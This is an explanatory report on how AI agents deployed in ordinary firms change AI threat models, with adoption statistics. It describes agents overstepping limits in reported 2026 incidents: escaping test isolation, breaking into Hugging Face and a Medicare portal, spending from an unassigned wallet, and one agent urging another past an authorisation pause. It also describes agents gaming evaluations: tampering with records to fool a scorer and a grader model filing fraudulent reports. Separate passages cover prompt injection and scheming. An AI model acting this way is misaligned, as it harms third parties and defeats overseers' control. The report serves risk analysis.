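# How AI agents in ordinary businesses change the threat model for AI risk

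## What an agent is and how it enters an ordinary business

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing records, as well as producing text. Shops, insurers and wholesalers now use agents for routine office work. Few of these businesses trained the AI model inside the agent, and many have no staff who could test it. Their use of agents affects the threat model for AI, which is an account of what could go wrong, where it would start, how it would spread and who could stop it. The older threat model focused on a handful of specialist AI companies.

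Those companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, are developers. They train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which many products are built. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business. Some deployers are banks or technology companies with departments of AI engineers. An ordinary firm is a deployer whose business is not AI and which has no specialists in testing AI systems.

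A hypothetical wholesaler with 40 employees sells catering supplies to restaurants. Its agent answers customer email and updates invoices. To do this, it can read and send email through the shared orders mailbox, look up customer and delivery records, and change invoices in the accounting package. An office manager looks after it alongside other work.

### How the agent works

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that turns some of the model's output into actions and turns the results back into input. The scaffold supplies tools and other aids, such as a mail connection or a memory of earlier tasks. Together they run a loop: plan a step,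 act, observe the outcome, repeat. (By "plan" Reid and colleagues mean only that the output resembles what a person would produce when planning.)

Suppose a restaurant emails its wholesaler to say it was charged for twelve cases of glasses but received ten. The harness passes the email to the model, together with the agent's written instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the invoice. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a request for the delivery note, which shows ten cases, and then a request to change the invoice. The harness may stop here and wait for a person to approve the change. If nobody has set up such a checkpoint, the harness makes the change. In one more turn, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

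The harness, not the model, acts on the invoice, using the permissions someone has given the agent. A permission is the right to read, create, change or delete something in a particular system. The agent's reach is the set of records, accounts and systems that its permissions allow it to affect. A wholesaler that wants its agent to correct two or three invoices a day may well give it a login that can alter every invoice on file.

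Everything the agent works from arrives as text in the same input, whether the wholesaler or a stranger wrote it. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats that text as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Attacking the wholesaler this way requires only the address of its orders mailbox, not a password to its systems.

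Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Reid and colleagues point out that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. The six agencies add that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions. A conventional program that totals an invoice correctly once will do so again, but one success is weaker evidence that an agent will. Evaluation, the systematic testing of how an AI system behaves before or during use, therefore requires repeated trials and has to continue after the agent is in service.

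### Four routes into a firm

The least conspicuous way for an agent to enter a firm is through software the firm already pays for, such as Business Central, Microsoft's package for accounts, stock and sales. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot and agent capabilities* says that the package's AI features are on unless an administrator switches them off, although an agent needs some further set-up before it runs. One of the available agents is similar to the wholesaler's. Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent* says that it monitors a company mailbox, finds the sender among the registered customers, checks stock, drafts a quote, revises it by email and converts it to an order once the customer agrees. It cannot work with invoices.

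Microsoft chose this agent's model, which runs on its own Azure OpenAI service, and wrote the instructions, which the firm can neither see nor change. Microsoft also set the permissions that come with the agent, though the firm's own mail administrator has to open the mailbox, according to Microsoft's set-up guide. Microsoft tested the agent on over 70 cases, including unknown customers, overdue balances and requests for discounts the agent must not promise. It keeps prompts and responses for 20 days, but its staff can open them only to deal with a support request. So a wrong quote in daily use would most likely come to light when an employee reviewed the outgoing message, as the agent's design calls for, or when the customer complained.

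Other vendors sell similar features. Intuit has an agent inside QuickBooks, its small-business accounting package, that connects to Outlook or Gmail and drafts replies to enquiries for the owner to review. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) advertises an agent that answers customers on WhatsApp and that a business can set up "in minutes". In some products the customer does more of the design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and looks closely at HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to make their own agents by filling in templates. Breeze asks for human approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run in the background without that approval. The *Index* calls the finished agent a "joint product" because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

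Coding agents, which write and run programs, enter a firm through whoever does any programming there. At the wholesaler this might be one employee who maintains the website and a few stock reports. That employee picks the product and usually gets the vendor's models with it, as with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent's permissions depend on its mode. Anthropic offers several modes that balance convenience and oversight differently, and users can switch between them mid-session. Users who don't choose a mode get the vendor's default, which changed recently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, clears each action. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking through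 by reflex. If the firm has an administrator who knows about the setting, that person can choose a different default for the whole organisation.

Errors in code tend to surface quickly because whoever runs the program can see whether it works. But a stock report can run without an error message and still give the wrong total, and a firm with a single part-time programmer has no other programmer to read the code.

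Employees bring in agents themselves when they connect an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to their work accounts. OpenAI lets eligible users set a task to run whenever a new message reaches a connected Gmail account. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* announced new sales invoicing features for both assistants. A clerk at the wholesaler could give one assistant access to customer email and invoices without anyone raising a purchase order. OpenAI also sells more independent assistants called "dots", which take on continuing duties and act before the user asks. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that the company was extending dots to its Plus plan worldwide and that they were on by default for enterprise customers.

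With these assistants, the vendor chooses which models to offer, and the employee sets the permissions by clicking through a prompt. The permissions an employee can grant depend on the account. OpenAI may offer "Always allow" on an eligible personal account, but not as a lasting permission for members of a workspace managed by an organisation. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists further settings that let workspace administrators manage plugin installation, access to apps and the actions those apps may take. These settings do not apply when an employee signs in with a private account.

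Many employees seem to use AI outside their firm's controls. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a research company surveyed 492 knowledge workers in March 2026, and 52% said they had used AI tools for work without approval. Okta sells software for controlling access, and everyone in the sample already worked with AI, so the share among all office staff is probably lower. SC Media reported an average of about 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies, or about 17 at a firm of 40. Not all of these are agents, but if one is and it sends a customer the wrong price, only the employee who connected it would know to check it. The office manager would see a pricing mistake and might blame the clerk.

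The wholesaler in the example got its agent by the remaining route, from an outside integrator, a contractor who connects a model to a firm's existing systems and fits it to the firm's procedures. According to Reid and colleagues, some companies that sell agents also send engineers to tailor them inside the customer's business, so a firm can buy an agent without having technical expertise of its own. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) write that an integrator's work for a small or medium-sized company should include deciding which systems the agent may read or write, designing approvals, building tests and monitoring, and preparing employees to supervise. This is a position paper with no field data, and the good practice it describes may differ from typical practice.

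Koch and Wellbrock recommend three patterns for agents. A read-first agent searches, compares and drafts but cannot write to any system. A prepare-and-approve agent prepares a record or an email for a person to confirm. A standard-case agent handles narrowly defined routine cases on its own and escalates any case that deviates from them. The wholesaler's agent is a standard-case agent. It answers common questions, corrects small invoice discrepancies and sends everything else to the office manager.

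The integrator chose the model for the wholesaler and set the agent's permissions. The wholesaler consented, but had little basis for judging whether the agent needed them all. The contract determines whether anyone competent would notice a fault. An integrator who stays on to monitor the logs may see an odd pattern of corrections, but if the job ended at handover, only the office manager and the customers are left to notice. The integrator's choice of components can also matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that adds another supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker who takes over the component can then use the agent's access to reach account management, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

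### The older threat model and what changes

In the older threat model, a few expert developers train a model that could be dangerous in itself, because it might act outside human control or help someone make a weapon or carry out serious cyberattacks. The risk comes from the model's capabilities and spreads once the model is in use outside the company. The developer's own specialists are best placed to stop it, since they test the model before release and can advise holding it back.

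Much published safety work follows this outline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards, which are reports on the testing of a model or product. Staufer and colleagues found that these cards concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. OpenAI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for cyber capabilities. Business software companies treat safety mainly as legal compliance and data security. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card for the agent itself, not just for the model inside it.

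A developer tests a model at one company before releasing it. Many ordinary businesses then deploy the same model, each with its own instructions, tools and data, and no test before release can cover all of those combinations.

An ordinary business also has a different kind of overseer. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping an agent's activity visible enough for the humans responsible to interpret it and intervene. At a developer, those humans include professional model testers, while at the wholesaler the job falls to the office manager, who knows what a correct invoice looks like but has no training in how language models fail. Vendors still leave some testing to people in this position. Microsoft warns that its sales agent may give uneven results with fields a customer has added to Business Central, and advises testing them thoroughly.

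An agent's access also changes when a business starts using it. Before release, a developer can run a model in a test environment with nothing real at stake. The wholesaler's agent works on live mail and real invoices, and people may add to its permissions after installation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners hold that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each firm has to judge for itself whether changing an invoice is a low-risk task.

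The last change is that firms that have never dealt with one another may depend on the same supplier's model, often through different products. Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A fault in one of these could appear in many businesses at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Staufer and colleagues also see a possible advantage in this concentration, because evaluators have only a handful of models to understand.

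## Three views of where serious failures will arise

AI risk researchers disagree about how much these changes matter. On the developer view, the worst danger is still inside the developers, which have the strongest models and use them before anyone else can. On the deployer view, the danger will spread to deployers and build up across them as agents from different firms interact. On the normal-technology view, agents are an ordinary technology that will spread slowly, fail in familiar ways and stay within the control of existing institutions.

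Where to spend effort depends on which of the three views is right. If the developer view is right, a wholesaler's controls over its invoices are a side issue, and the priority is to find out what a few AI companies do with models nobody else has seen. On the deployer view, the priority is the traffic between firms' agents, which no single firm can observe. On the normal-technology view, much of the work belongs to the accountants, insurers, managers and regulators who already deal with error and fraud.

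### The developer view

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* on the fact that every model exists inside the company that trained it before it exists anywhere else. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They use "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only within the developer's own organisation, and they expect a growing share of the most capable systems' work to happen there. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and some future systems may never be released to the public.

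They give two commercial reasons for a developer to keep its best model to itself. First, a developer that uses a strong model for AI research can multiply its scarcest and most expensive staff, from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Those extra researchers would help build the next model, so a small lead could grow into a large one, whereas selling access to the model would help competitors catch up. Second, many developers are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. If a company expects that the first developer to reach AGI will take most of the market, it has good reason not to share its best model.

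Models in internal use may also have fewer restrictions. Before release, a developer usually trains a model to refuse certain requests and limits what it can do, but Stix and colleagues point out that the developer can use the model internally before taking any of these steps. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Internal agents may have wider permissions too. An agent that helps with AI research could plausibly need access to the company's code and computing clusters, and permission to add its own work to the code base. In the extreme case, it could change the training or the oversight of its successor. If it altered the training, it could affect every firm that later used that model, whereas the wholesaler's agent can at worst alter every invoice on file.

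Stix and colleagues are most concerned about a loss of control through scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming agent doing AI research could gather access and resources while helping to build the systems meant to catch it. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company whose research sped up out of public view could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before any government noticed.

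Legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Release also brings public scrutiny, and companies often fix the problems it reveals. Outsiders cannot find faults in a system they don't know exists. By this reasoning, an ordinary firm is a comparatively safe place for a model, because models arrive there late, with restrictions in place and many people looking for faults.

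Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had almost no public evidence of what developers' internal agents could access, and they argued from incentives. Some evidence appeared the following year.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

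OpenAI let the evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the effort did not improve their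 scores.

The conditions fit the developer view well. The main model was unreleased, its safeguards were down, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test that rewarded hacking. Few wholesalers will do anything similar. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of OpenAI's current flagship. But the incident was not scheming as Stix and colleagues describe it. Agents tampered with records to fool a scoring program, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

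OpenAI's oversight was poor. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several chances to act. Hugging Face noticed the breach first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the agents. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models Hugging Face hosts for the public.

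A public agency in Australia did worse at noticing a breach. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way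 too long’*, 2026).

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Most dated from May or June, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company took months to discover or disclose them. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped a test environment.

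An obvious objection to the developer view is that a threat model covering only AI labs leaves out most of the people who have to defend themselves against agents that escape from them. Many of the victims were not AI companies. One was Services Australia, which pays benefits and health claims. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a German-language coding forum to which OpenAI's agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits. Fortune (2026) reported a link to Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times.

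Stix and colleagues could answer that none of these organisations had put the agents to work. The failures began at a developer, which was best placed to prevent them, and training office managers would not have helped. OpenAI's remedies are consistent with this: stronger isolation, less internet access and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning.

The answer is weaker for the future. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If a model becomes dangerous once it passes some fixed level of skill, any deployer may soon have a dangerous one. But if the danger comes from having a much stronger model than anyone else, it stays with the developers for as long as they keep their lead.

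### The deployer view

Safety researchers usually test one AI system at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trace this habit to an assumption that AGI will arrive as a single system. They ask readers to take seriously an alternative, "patchwork AGI", in which general capability would first appear in a group of coordinating agents with different skills and tools, even if no agent has it alone.

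Suppose one company's agent is good at finding suppliers, another's at negotiating and a third's at moving money. Each could pass its own developer's tests, but nobody would have tested them together, because they belong to different companies and interact only in the course of business.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the setting in which they would meet. The paper predicts that a new economic layer will form around agents, because they are multiplying and new technical standards let them connect to tools and to one another. This layer could form by design or by accident, and it could be more or less permeable, depending on how much the activity inside it affects the human economy. In an impermeable one, the wholesaler's agent and a restaurant's agent could haggle over practice invoices with no money at stake. In a fully permeable one, they could agree on a price overnight, and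 a driver would deliver the order in the morning. An accidental, fully permeable agent economy is just agents taking part in ordinary commerce, and the paper treats this as the default.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when two of a restaurant's agents each reorder the same glasses. Conflict arises when goals differ. A restaurant's agent might dispute every delivery because disputes often win refunds, until the wholesaler's agent starts rejecting every complaint. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. One of the report's cases is the German retail petrol market, where competing stations used pricing software. Such software can keep prices high without any agreement between station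 owners.

A petrol station is an ordinary firm, and its owner could have checked the software carefully and found nothing wrong, because the harm comes from how several stations' programs respond to one another. This is the main reason to think careful deployers are not enough to prevent such harm.

Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely, and several are easy to imagine among small businesses. One side's agent may lack information that the other side has. Competition may favour agents that behave badly, for instance if a vendor keeps whichever version wins the most disputes. Feedback between agents can push prices or stock levels further and further from normal. A group of agents may behave in ways that none of their owners chose. Each new connection between agents also gives an attacker another way in.

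The Hugging Face incident, which nobody at OpenAI had planned, lends this view some support, although it happened inside a developer. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. In one exchange, an agent wrote that an action would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

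The comparison is limited because most of those agents were copies of one model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test. A wholesaler's agent and its customers' agents have different instructions and often opposed interests, so it is harder to imagine them working together on that scale.

A sceptic can fairly question whether AI agents in ordinary businesses have caused much accumulated harm. The best-documented failures of 2026 came from developers. Small errors in unrelated businesses also tend to offset one another, as when one firm overcharges and another undercharges, so they have little effect on the economy as a whole.

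The published record is a poor guide here because developers write most of it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching through billions of runs. A wholesaler has no comparable way to search and little reason to publish what it finds. Counts of published incidents will therefore make developers look like the main source of failure whether or not they are. Errors can offset one another only if they have separate causes, and firms that use the same model may all undercharge at once.

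A further, practical objection is that if nearly all agents run on three companies' models, those companies seem the natural place to fix any fault, which leads back to the developer view. Tomašev and colleagues would put controls on the marketplace as well. They propose that agents trade inside purpose-built economies, sealed off or partly open, with audit records, reputation systems and human oversight. This makes sense for problems like petrol pricing, where every model may be working as its developer intended. But somebody would have to build and run such a marketplace, and firms would have to use it even though ordinary email already works.

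### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through people and institutions that need time to adjust, though they don't claim that its effects will be small. They think it is a mistake to treat AI like a separate species. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

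*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a long causal chain between an advance in AI and its impact on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a company develops it. So they agree with the deployer view about where failures will happen, but disagree about how fast failures will come and how bad they will be.

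Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the chain into four stages. In the wholesaler's case, a developer might first train a better model, which a software company then builds into an accounting package. Third, an office manager could learn which jobs the agent does well. Eventually, in the fourth stage, the firm might reorganise its order desk, and its accountant and insurer might change their own rules to suit. A breakthrough at the developer speeds up only the first stage. The others depend on people, and at each one somebody has a chance to refuse, correct or regulate.

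The guide gives two examples of how slow adoption can be. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. And although most American doctors said in a 2024 survey that they used AI, this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor call these overlapping guardrails, since one can hold where another fails.

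A wholesaler has fewer outside checks on its work than a licensed profession does. No professional body licenses its office managers, but customers complain about wrong invoices, auditors sample the accounts, and courts enforce contracts. An agent that bills for twelve cases instead of ten is making a mistake that clerks have always made, and businesses already have ways to correct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that people can control AI without aligning it, by limiting from outside what a system can do, whatever goals it may have. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety.

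They do not deny that agents are unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that both men helped to write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents might each get 95 invoices in 100 right. If one always fails on credit notes and the other fails at random, the office manager need only check the first agent's credit notes but must check everything the second produces. This kind of unreliability is a reason to expect slow adoption, if firms notice it before they hand over the work.

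The OpenAI incidents are hard to reconcile with the claim that control is easy. OpenAI has specialists, monitoring software and every reason to contain its agents, yet the agents repeatedly got past its restrictions between May and July. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the causes were mundane. IT Pro reported that both developers put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Companies can correct both without new science. Institutions also reacted much as proponents of the normal-technology view would expect. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. This reply works only if the first failures are mild enough to learn from.

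Vendors' default settings can also change how people use AI quickly. Use of thinking models had hardly changed in a year, but the guide that cites the 1% figure also says it rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose them automatically. The AI features in Business Central and the dots that OpenAI provides to enterprise customers are also on by default. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that deployment is not diffusion, and that a firm with an agent switched on has not yet rebuilt its work around it. That is a good answer about productivity but a less convincing one about risk, because an agent with access to the orders mailbox can misuse it on the first day, before the firm has learned to get much value from the agent.

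Some critics argue, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* does, that the framework plays down how much superintelligent AI could change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even an AI able to improve itself would face bottlenecks outside its own design that no technical improvement would remove. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis might be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one.

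### Where the views part

The three groups have mostly not replied to one another, and none set out to make forecasts about small wholesalers. Some of the predictions below come from their own statements, and others follow from their premises.

| Point of disagreement | Developer view | Deployer view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Matters little, since developers may keep their best models for themselves | Fast, with agents trading before anyone has set rules for them | Slow, because habits and institutions change more slowly than software |
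| Quality of oversight | Worst inside developers, where outsiders cannot look | Patchy within each firm and absent between firms | Good enough in most trades, and better with experience |
| Growth of permissions | Widest at developers, perhaps extending to the training of new models | Wide in ordinary firms, and wider still once agents connect | Gradual, as agents prove reliable |
| Correlation of failures | High among many copies of a model inside one company | High across firms that share models or trade with each other | Low, because firms use agents differently and have separate checks |
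| Severity | Few events, any of which could be catastrophic | Small losses that can add up to a large one | Ordinary business losses and some serious accidents |

Adoption figures would support the deployer view if they counted firms that could switch on an agent tomorrow, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view if they counted only firms that have reorganised their work around one. For a threat model, it is more useful to know how many firms have agents that can already change something important, and how often those agents act.

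The time it takes to notice a failure is a rough measure of oversight. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Stix and colleagues would see such a delay as a reason for outsiders to inspect developers. Someone who holds the deployer view might say that if specialists need eight weeks, an office manager may never notice. But an intrusion into a distant server is easy to overlook, while an invoice that overcharges goes straight to a customer who has a reason to complain. Ordinary firms may be quite good at catching errors that cost a customer money and bad at catching all others, including those in the customer's favour.

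Researchers would have to follow the same agents over several years to learn how their permissions grow. The normal-technology view is plausible if firms widen an agent's access after it has done well and remove access when a job ends. If firms add access but never remove it, an agent's permissions will grow even when its work stays the same, and a fault that was harmless in its first year may cause damage in its fifth.

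Correlated failures should be easier to observe. If the same mistake appeared in unrelated firms within a few days and investigators traced it to one model, that would be strong evidence against the idea that differences between firms prevent them from failing together. It would not show which of the other two views is right, because the fault would have started with a developer and the losses would have come from the number of firms that depended on the model.

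Severity is the hardest point to settle, because all three views are compatible with years of minor trouble. Stix and colleagues fear an event that might happen only once, and small losses look the same at first whether or not they will eventually add up to serious harm. Near misses, in which an agent had enough access to do great damage and only luck prevented it, would be more informative than the sum of losses.

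## How many businesses use agents, and what the forecasts say

Nobody has published a count of the firms whose agents can already change something important. The published figures for 2026 range from about 17% to nearly 90% of businesses, but they measure things that are easier to ask about.

Much of the confusion comes from treating five quantities as one. The wholesaler has used AI if a clerk drafted an email with ChatGPT last week. It has paid for AI if it subscribes to an AI product, even if nobody opens it. It has an agent on trial while the office manager tests one on a few old invoices, and an agent in regular use once that agent handles the orders mailbox every day. It has an agent with write access if the agent can change records or spend money. An agent on trial may already have a login that lets it change every invoice on file, and one that only looks up delivery notes can run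 daily for a year without write access.

### The Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI

The best source on AI use among American businesses is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, excluding farms, split into six panels that are each surveyed once every 12 weeks. Only about 10% of the sample, or some 117,000 businesses, responded in the winter of 2025–26.

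The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Growth then picked up, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share was 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 19.5% in early May and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Single readings are noisy. The share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026, but it is unlikely that so many firms stopped using AI in two weeks.

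In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged six surveys at a time to smooth out the noise. Over the six that ended on 4 October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees (the wholesaler's size) and 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The share was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees. One likely reason, given in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), is that young firms are keen users of AI and tend to be small.

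AI use depends on a firm's industry as much as on its size. In early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, but only about 14% of retailers did. Bonney and colleagues list wholesale among the sectors that lag, and distribution and sourcing among the business functions where firms are least likely to use AI. Most firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer, and sales and marketing is the most common. A wholesaler that uses an agent to correct invoices is therefore well ahead of its industry in adopting AI.

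Two changes in the survey's wording make its results hard to compare over longer periods. Until mid-November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". A wholesaler that used AI only to write email could correctly answer no. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and reported use almost doubled from one survey to the next, according to TechInformed. Allen found that the increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, which makes sense if many manufacturers were using AI in the office and not on the production line.

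The second change, which Willison noticed, took effect on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the Bureau began asking firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained that this was formerly called AI. In Kent Applied's table, the first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the previous 24.6%. The new name seems to have made little difference, though two surveys are limited evidence. Neither wording separates agents from other AI, and "virtual agents" appear only as an example of what a firm might count.

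### Why other sources give higher figures

Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from payments rather than survey answers. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of the main sources. By that measure, 55.9% had adopted AI in September 2026. The October figure was 56.8%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

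Executives give even higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, and found that 69% of firms used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI.

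| Source | Sample | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Same survey by size, from Willison | Firms with 250 or more employees; firms with one to four | As above | Six-survey average to 4 October 2026 | 40.7%; 23.3% |
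| Ramp's index, from Benaich | Over 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Any payment for AI in the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

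Part of the gap comes from how the surveys weight firms. Suppose nine firms have five employees each and a tenth has 255. If only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but 85% of employees work at a firm that does. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts each firm once, and Allen points out that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights its survey of executives by employment, and in November 2025 it estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI, when the Census figure was 18%.

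Allen thinks such differences in whom a survey samples and what unit it counts are probably the main reason the results diverge. The Census researchers' figures suggest these differences explain less than Allen thinks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Bureau's results by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. That still leaves a gap of 46 points between two employment-weighted estimates from roughly the same months.

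Allen's other explanations must then account for more of the difference. Firms that answer the Census Bureau may think only substantial use is worth reporting. Executives may know more about what goes on in their firms, and may also feel some pressure to say they have embraced AI. In any case, executives can say yes when their firms' use of AI is slight. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

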